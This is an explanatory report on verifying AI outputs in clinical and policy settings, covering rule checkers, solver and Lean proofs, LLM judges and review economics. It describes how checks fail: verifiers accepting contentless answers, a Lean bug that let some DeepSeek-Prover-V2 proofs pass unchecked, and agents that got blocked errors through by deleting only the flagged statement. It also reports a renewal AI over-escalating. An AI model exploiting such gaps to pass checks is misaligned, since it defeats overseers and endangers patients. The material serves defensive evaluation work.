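Some models accept answers with no content. When Huang and colleagues submitted single symbols such as "{" as answers, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of them. The much larger general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%, and two versions of xVerify, a checker that returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted 0.2%.

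Gupta and Joshi describe an exception to this pattern, a model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model.

Where good rules aren't available, Huang and colleagues recommend letting a rule decide first and having a model reconsider only the answers the rule rejected. This accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and over 98% of the accepted answers were right. The design is sensible for training, but the rule is no longer a binding check because the model can overturn any rejection. For text that people will act on, it is safer to convert answers to a standard form before the rule runs and send the remaining rejections to a person.

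### NegEx, a rule for free text

NegEx is a widely used algorithm that decides whether a sentence in a patient record describes a finding as absent. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, it starts with a sentence and a finding in it, such as "cyanoses" (bluish skin) in "Extremities showed no cyanoses". It then searches the sentence for phrases from three lists:

- phrases that negate a finding after them, such as "no signs of"
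- phrases that negate a finding before them, such as "unlikely"
- phrases that look like negations but don't negate the finding, such as "not only"

NegEx gives the same result every time, and anyone can read the lists to see why, but it still makes mistakes. If "no longer" isn't on a list, NegEx counts "Her chest no longer feels tight" as a report of chest tightness. A version that applies "no" to every later finding would record the tightness in "No rash, chest tightness since noon" as absent, and the participant might then get the drug.

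For other sentences, the labels "present" and "absent" aren't enough. "Stop the drug if chest tightness develops" contains no negation, but the patient doesn't have the symptom yet. *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish* describes an extension called ConText, which also labels findings as hypothetical or historical.

The lists work best on notes like those they were written for. *Negation's Not Solved* reports that NegEx's original test used 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries at one medical centre, and argues that tuning a system to one collection of notes is easier than making it work on others. A hospital would therefore need to test NegEx on its own notes to know how reliable it is there. Until then, NegEx is better used as a signal than as a binding check.

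### Translating a policy into logic

A constraint solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. To test whether a conclusion follows from a policy and the known facts, software uses the solver to look for a case in which the policy and facts hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows.

Suppose the policy is "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness, unless a physician has cleared them. Give no more than 40 mg a day." An AI assistant tells a nurse, "She reported chest tightness, but 20 mg a day is a low dose, so she can have it." The check has five steps:

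1. A language model defines the variables: *tight* and *cleared*, which are true or false, *dose*, in mg per day, and *allowed*.
2. The model turns the policy into a rule: *allowed* is true exactly when (*tight* is false or *cleared* is true) and *dose* ≤ 40.
3. The model turns the answer into facts (*tight* is true, *dose* = 20) and a conclusion (*allowed* is true).
4. The solver looks for a case that fits the rule and the facts but makes *allowed* false. It finds one, with *cleared* false.
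5. The solver looks for a case that makes *allowed* true. It finds one, with *cleared* true.

The assistant's answer therefore neither follows from the policy nor contradicts it. The outcome depends on whether a physician has cleared the participant, which the assistant didn't mention, so the nurse needs to find out. If the assistant had added that no physician had cleared the participant, step 5 would have found no case, and the answer would have contradicted the policy.

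The solver's two steps are exact, but the language model can make mistakes in the other three:

| Step | Mistranslation | An answer the check then misjudges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *tight* means severe tightness only | "Her tightness is mild, so she can have 20 mg a day." | missed fault |
| 2 | the rule leaves out the physician's clearance | "A physician cleared her, so she can have 20 mg a day." | false alarm |
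| 3 | *dose* is 20 instead of 60 | "She has no symptoms, so she can have 20 mg three times a day." | missed fault |
| 3 | *cleared* is true because of the word "clear" | "She has tightness but her ECG is clear, so she can have 20 mg a day." | missed fault |

The solver can't detect any of these mistakes, because each one produces valid logic. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train AI agents to use a solver and warn that a successful solver run doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. *VerifiQuant* calls translation the dominant source of error in such systems.

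### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, report tests of it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first released in November 2025. Language models translate a policy document into rules once, and people can then correct the rules. Three language models separately translate each answer. The service first checks whether the stated facts contradict the rules, because every conclusion follows logically from a contradiction. By default, it returns "Valid" only if the three translations agree and the answer follows from the rules.

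In a puzzle about park tickets, a solver caught a mistake that two Claude models approved. A senior has $35.40, and a ticket costs $35.75 with the normal discount. A chatbot answered that the senior didn't have enough money. The solver found that the senior could get in for $35.34 by buying credits at a reduced price, even though using credits lowers the senior discount.

The headline result is 99.4% "soundness", which the developers define as 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions. A check that never approved anything would score 100%. The test had 1,689 decisions, a third of them on faulty answers:

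| Method | Faulty answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, three verdicts must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| LLM judge, one verdict with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

About one approval in 18 was wrong, which is much less reassuring than 99.4%. With a single translation, the service did about as well as three LLM verdicts that had to agree, so its strictness comes largely from requiring the translations to match. The service approved only about one correct answer in seven. An and colleagues accept this because a rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. A team would need enough staff to handle the rejections.

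No human had corrected the rules in this test. In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human corrections reduced wrong approvals from 2 of 18 to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 of 44. The reviewers had run some of the test questions while making the corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

One problem in the airline rules was a missed exception. The policy begins by refusing refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but much later it allows refunds in special circumstances. The translation made the refusal absolute, which contradicted another rule that gave refunds to passengers the airline had denied boarding.

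Reviewers should also look for variables that the software has wrongly combined. Amazon's service merges variables from different parts of a document when the embeddings of their text have a high cosine similarity. "Whether the participant may take the drug" and "whether the participant must stop the drug" might well be similar enough to be merged.

Formal rules are hard to review. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with readable summaries of the requests the policy allowed.

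### Comparing translations

Hall and Eiers had more success on a narrower task. They trained small models to translate loan covenants (financial limits a borrower must respect) into formulas. A solver then applies each formula to every new set of figures. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 94.8% of questions correctly this way. Before training, it answered 64.8% correctly by reading the covenant and figures directly.

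Hall and Eiers also used the formulas to check other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0% of the 2,527 questions correctly. The formulas flagged 95.6% of its errors but also 5.7% of its correct answers, or roughly 72 real errors and 140 false alarms. When Hall and Eiers kept only formulas that two separately trained models had provably agreed on, which covered 92% of the covenants, false alarms fell to at most 0.8% of correct answers.

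Agreement between translations doesn't prove that they are right. Of 132 agreed formulas, 19 differed from the reference formula, mostly because they applied a limit too early. Ordinary testing missed such errors. Of 397 formulas that passed every test case, the solver proved that 50 (12.6%) would differ from the reference in some other case. The reference formulas came from two AI models whose readings matched, and no expert reviewed them, so a misreading shared by both models would have gone unnoticed.

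A formula can still be useful without matching the policy exactly, as long as it errs in the safe direction. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, explain that a rule a system enforces must be at least as strict as the requirement, because a weaker rule lets violations through. A stricter rule rejects some correct cases. Their example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", which a language model might translate as any of these rules:

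- Every request must include valid credentials of some kind.
- Both sides must prove their identity with certificates.
- Both sides must do so, and the request must also carry a signed token for payments.

The method uses a solver to order such candidates by strictness, then prompts an LLM about the difference between two neighbouring rules. Here, the LLM would have to decide whether requests with a valid credential but no certificate exchange still count as authenticated. In 20 cases that experts reviewed, the method never chose an unsafe rule, while choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25%. When the same LLM judged each candidate separately, it chose an unsafe rule in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. But a partial review of 152 more statements found three rules from the method that were too weak.

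These methods still need a language model or a person to judge meaning. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a program checks the translated rules for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and an LLM judge compares their meaning with the original instructions. The resulting rules can bind an agent's actions, but the judge's comparison is only a signal that they are the right rules.

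### What a proof establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five collections of Lean problems and found many formal statements that differed from the problems they were supposed to express. One left out the condition that a vector space has finitely many dimensions. Others used subtraction on natural numbers, where Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

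The same definition could make a dose limit useless. If someone writes the 40 mg limit as "40 − dose ≥ 0" and makes the dose a natural number, a 60 mg dose passes because Lean evaluates 40 − 60 as 0. Every other dose passes too, so a proof that an AI system always respects this limit would be correct but would not rule out any dose.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, including several versions of the same collections. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically confirmed 398 of the faults, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a full kernel check, and at least three proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

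*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean to check whether an AI agent's actions comply with a policy, and it limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs. If a participant's record wrongly shows a physician's clearance, a proof that the agent followed the rule does not protect the participant.

### The embedding gap

A verifier can prove that a neural network classifier assigns the same label to every vector in a region of the embedding space. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such regions and the sentences they should represent.

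In one example, a chatbot must recognise when users ask whether it is human. A developer starts with "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and draws a region around its embedding and those of similar sentences. The verifier then proves that the classifier labels every point in the region as this kind of question.

Few of the infinitely many vectors in the region correspond to real sentences, so new ways of asking the question may fall outside it. The region may also include sentences with other meanings. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase the example, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence's embedding lies in the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will label it wrongly.

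A smaller region is easier to prove things about but leaves out more of the sentences it should cover. Casadio and colleagues improved both ease of proof and coverage by fitting regions around the embeddings of rephrased sentences instead of using a fixed radius. A bad rephrasing or embedding can still put the wrong sentence inside the region.

A similarity gate has the same gap. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 provably accepts every unit-length vector within about 0.32 of the vector for the chest-tightness rule, but that region includes the vector for "Administer the study drug".

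## Combining signals and binding checks in an evaluation pipeline

A lookup or calculation can settle one property of an output, but outputs that people act on usually have several that matter. The designers of an evaluation pipeline give each property its own check and decide in advance what happens if a check fails or lacks the data it needs.

Suppose an AI agent in a hospital drafts this order: "Potassium chloride 40 mEq by mouth, once. Reason: potassium was 3.1 mmol/L this morning and kidney function is normal." Too little or too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heartbeat. This hospital allows at most 40 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts) a day, and only if a test from the past 24 hours shows potassium below 3.5 mmol/L.

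### A check for each property

| Property | Check | Evidence needed | If the check fails | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right patient | lookup of two identifiers | the original request and the patient register | block | block |
| Dose within the limit | unit conversion and calculation | dose, interval, other potassium orders, current limit | block | block and ask for the value |
| Required test done | lookup of the latest result and its time | laboratory system | block | block and request the test |
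| Reason supported | lookup of each value, then an LLM judge | laboratory results and notes | block for a wrong value; pharmacist if the judge objects | pharmacist |
| Nothing important missing | one question for each item on a written list | the full record and the list | pharmacist | pharmacist |

The patient check comes first because the later lookups depend on it. If the order has another patient's number, the laboratory lookup returns that patient's potassium level, and the order may pass every other check.

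The fourth check splits the work between a program and a judge because LLM judges are poor at catching misreported values. A majority of Ghafouri's judges flagged only 35% of them. A program can compare "3.1" with the value in the laboratory system, and the judge can decide whether "kidney function is normal" is a fair reading of the results.

For the fifth check, the hospital has to write down what an order must take into account, such as allergies, kidney disease and other drugs that raise potassium. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) found that such lists help. Gemma 4 recognised 13 of 14 items with missing information when the prompt stated which details a medical bill's documentation had to contain, and 7 when it didn't. The other three models also improved.

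Suppose the potassium result of 3.1 is two days old, this morning's result is 4.4, and the patient takes spironolactone, which raises potassium. The order passes the patient and dose checks, but the test lookup finds the 4.4 and blocks it. The other checks still run, so the pharmacist learns about the outdated value and the spironolactone at the same time. A judge that saw only the order would have little basis for rejecting it.

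Two published checkers show what a pipeline can return when data are missing. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) describes a rule-based checker for over-the-counter medicines that returns "ambiguous" if the strength or dose history is missing and "out of scope" if it has no rule for the drug. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses a scoring rule for appendicitis that returns a range when some inputs are missing. If the whole range lies on one side of the cut-off, the missing inputs can't change the decision.

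The pipeline also needs a check after release. The server in Ghafouri's simulation acknowledged orders without saving them, and a real system could do the same because of a fault. Software should therefore read the order back from the record before the agent reports placing it.

### Veto or average

Suppose the agent writes 400 mEq instead of 40, which could kill the patient. The order scores 0.96 for similarity to the hospital's standard order, 0.95 from a judge of its reasoning, and 0 for its dose. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined score is

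0.4 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.764

and the order clears a threshold of 0.75.

An order that fails completely on a property with weight w, and is perfect on everything else, scores 1 − w. A threshold of T can therefore let through a complete failure on any property whose weight is at most 1 − T. With five equal weights and a threshold of 0.75, an order could be for the wrong patient and still pass. A threshold just above 0.8 would prevent this, but it would also reject a safe order that scored 0.8 on every property because of unusual wording. A veto on wrong-patient orders avoids both problems because the threshold can stay at 0.75.

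Averages can also hide the value of a component. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a system that plans cancer treatment. Removing its cancer-staging calculator lowered exact staging accuracy by 18.8 percentage points, but end-to-end agreement with the reference fell by only 1.3 points. A team that looked only at end-to-end agreement might drop the calculator.

Each binding check adds false alarms. If five checks each independently block 2% of correct orders, together they block 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). In Hölter and colleagues' billing system, the worst finding determines the outcome, and a model's verdict for or against a claim counts only if the model quotes the documentation exactly. They compared this system with a single model doing the whole task on 36 synthetic cases. With MedGemma, the system reduced wrong approvals from 14 to 5. Gemma 4 made no wrong approvals either way,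 but its correct outcomes fell from 35 to 28 under the system. A strict design is therefore most useful when the model tends to approve too much.

### Layers in a simulated radiology department

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested rules and an LLM checker together. Six AI agents wrote radiology documentation for synthetic patients. In nearly half of the test cases, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body. The agents completed every case with three levels of protection:

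| Protection | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | no blocks |
| Permissions and 11 rules | 16.7% | 36% |
| Permissions, rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% | 32% |

The full set of protections removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. These gains are much smaller than the 97% detection rate in Ghafouri's study, probably because the agents made these errors themselves, while Ghafouri's faults were planted and closely matched the checker's rules.

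Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a default that rejected any status claim without a defined check. This default is safe, but a team that uses it has to keep adding rules for common claims, or its reviewers will keep having to deal with unnecessary blocks. The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise and resubmit.

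Resubmission also let a serious error through in 24% of the attempts that had been justifiably blocked, for example because the agent removed only the statement that the rule had rejected. A pipeline should rerun every check after a revision and send the case to a person after a second block.

In the misleading cases, 58% of the false written statements cited the misleading document, so a check that only requires some document to support a claim could pass them. Replacing the checker with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't reduce errors for the two agents tested. For the potassium order, the pipeline should give the laboratory system priority over an outside letter and call the pharmacist when the two disagree.

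### When a judge's pass can replace review

Let p be the probability that an output is still faulty when it reaches the reviewer, r the share of those faults that the reviewer catches, H the average harm from a fault and c the cost of a review. Review pays for itself when

p × r × H > c

Suppose a review costs $20, prevents a harm of $100,000 and catches every fault. Review then pays whenever p is above 20/100,000, or 0.02%.

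The judge from the earlier prevalence example misses 15% of faults and flags 3% of correct outputs. When 1% of orders are faulty, about 0.16% of the orders it passes still have faults (15 in 9,618). The expected harm is $156 per passed order, far more than the $20 cost of a review. A reviewer who caught only 30% of the remaining faults would still prevent about $47 of harm per order.

On these figures, the judge could replace review only if it missed fewer than 1.9% of faults. To support that claim at 95% confidence, a team would need to plant about 155 realistic errors, and the judge would have to catch them all. If 5% of orders were faulty, the limit would be 0.37%, and the judge would have to catch all of about 810 planted errors.

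Binding checks can lower p before the judge runs. If they remove 90% of the faults and the judge still misses 15% of the rest, p after a pass is 0.015%, and review is no longer worthwhile. But the faults that the checks miss may also be harder for the judge to catch. If it misses 65% of them, as Ghafouri's majority did with misreported values, p after a pass is 0.067%, and review is worthwhile again.

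The judge remains useful even when pharmacists must review every order. It flags fewer than 4% of orders, and these include 85% of the faulty ones, so pharmacists should review the flagged orders first and give them more time. If no pharmacist responds, the order stays blocked and the system calls the responsible clinician.

The result is different when mistakes are cheap and staff can undo them. Suppose the same agent sorts finished orders into categories for a monthly report, and correcting a wrong category costs $50 of staff time. Reviewing each order for $20 would save money only if more than 40% of the categories were wrong. At a 1% fault rate, errors cost an average of 50 cents per order. A judge with the same error rates as before prevents 42.5 cents of that. If each judge call costs 5 cents and checking each flag costs $1 of a clerk's time, the hospital saves about 34 cents per order,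 and nobody needs to review the orders the judge passes.

The harm figure is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows it precisely. If the average harm were $10,000, the threshold for the medication order would be 0.2%, and the judge's pass would be enough. A hospital should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest harm it considers plausible.

### The case for letting a judge decide

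No formal rule can determine whether an explanation will mislead a patient, so either an LLM judge or a person has to assess properties like this. Human review may be slow, and the delay can harm the patient. If that harm is equivalent to $200 on average, a $20 review has a total cost of $220. Review is then worthwhile only when p is above 0.22%, so if the judge's check leaves p at 0.16%, the pipeline should release the order without human review.

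Utah is testing a version of this argument with Doctronic, an AI service that has renewed prescriptions there since January 2026 from a list of about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication, and notes that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people stop taking medicines for many reasons, but a fair comparison has to include the harm from delay.

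Delay isn't always the only alternative, however. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, up to a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. This short supply gives a clinician time to review the renewal.

The pilot's schedule for reducing human review looks fast. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before release and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. If physicians found no faults in 250 renewals, the true fault rate could still be about 1.2%. About 15,000 renewals without a fault would be needed to support a rate of 0.02%, the threshold for the potassium order. Most renewals, though not all, are less dangerous than that order.

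The company reported 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That is at least 0.56% of the renewals reviewed, even if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests, although not every such disagreement would have led to harm. The AI also seems to escalate too often. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said it often sends uncontroversial decisions to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

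An escalation rule also can't respond to information that the system never receives. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the service can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. The state office didn't recommend requiring access to full records, but it proposed stricter conditions for some drugs. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it wants two binding checks. A missing current laboratory value would block release, and any sign of bleeding would send the request to a physician.

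### Reviewers make mistakes too

How a judge compares with a person also depends on how accurately people review. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* cites error rates that can exceed 1% when pharmacists check that a bottle contains the right medicine. In *Grading the Graders*, a simple rule that checked for missing laboratory results caught three overconfident AI diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

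Reviewers who see an AI's advice can adopt its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Physicians scored 84.9% when the advice had no planted errors and 73.3% when three of the six recommendations contained one.

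Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. Having physicians record their own answer first, a common precaution, wasn't enough to prevent this.

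Some studies report much lower rates of harm, but their denominators differ. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer made pathologists' answers worse in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the harm occurred in about a tenth of the cases where it was possible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about tumour samples in 38 of 560 assessments, while right advice corrected an error in 29.

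A pipeline should therefore not show the pharmacist only "passed". It can list what each check established and which questions remain open, such as whether the patient's kidneys can handle the dose. A judge's score may also be a helpful warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received AI advice, half of it with planted errors. One group also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues.

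### Tools whose output nobody rechecks

Aircraft and car makers have long used software to check other software, under conditions set by their industries' standards. DO-330, from the US aviation standards body RTCA, describes how to qualify a tool, or show that it is fit for a stated use. Qualification is required when a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The strictest requirements apply to tools that generate aircraft code, because they can introduce errors. Requirements are lighter for checking tools, which can only miss errors, but for the most critical software they increase if the team uses a tool's results to skip other checks.

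ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce or miss an error, and by how likely other steps are to prevent or detect the malfunction. A checking tool needs no qualification if later steps would almost certainly reveal its mistakes. If later steps wouldn't reveal them, the tool falls into the most demanding of three classes.

By this reasoning, the same LLM judge belongs in the lowest class when a pharmacist independently checks every order, and in the highest when the judge's pass is enough to release the order. If the pharmacist tends to trust the pass, the judge belongs above the lowest class, even though a person formally reviews every order. These standards don't bind hospitals, but their central requirement applies well to them. Before anyone relies on the judge alone, the team has to state which faults the judge must detect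 and under what conditions, then test the version it will use against that statement.

Official guidance on automated evaluation mostly concerns testing models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers evaluations graded by software, often with an LLM, to measure and compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide to benchmark tests. Neither document is intended for approving individual orders.

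### Keeping the pipeline reliable

The team should keep sending planted errors through the live pipeline to detect when a check has stopped working, using test patients so that nobody can receive the drug. Reviewing a sample of passed orders is a poor way to detect this, because if 0.16% of them are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains no faults about 73% of the time. The team should also include harmless edits, such as Ghafouri's reordered fields and a trailing zero added to a number, to detect a rise in false alarms. It can test the pharmacists in the same way by planting errors in their review queue.

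People outside the development team should write many of the cases. Frias's repaired gate looked useful until it was tested on text from another source, and rules tend to do well on the faults they were written to catch. Pharmacists at another hospital could write cases from their own incident reports. Once developers have used a case to improve the pipeline, it is no longer an independent test, so new cases are needed regularly.

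Rules also go out of date. Hölter and colleagues' system looks up which edition of the fee catalogue applied on the date of treatment, and does not evaluate a bill unless it finds exactly one edition. Dose limits need the same check, so each should have a start date, an end date and a named person who updates it.

A judge can change without the hospital doing anything. Eminovic and colleagues note that OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1-Sol, so the company could update the model behind that name. The effect on a fixed threshold can be large, as the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A team should use a dated version where one exists and run the same small test set every day. Ghafouri's judges repeated their verdicts 93.4% of the time, so about 13 changed verdicts in a set of 200 would be normal, while 40 would suggest that the model had changed. The team should then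 rerun the full set of planted errors and correct orders. Until it has the results, a pharmacist should review every order that the judge would have released.
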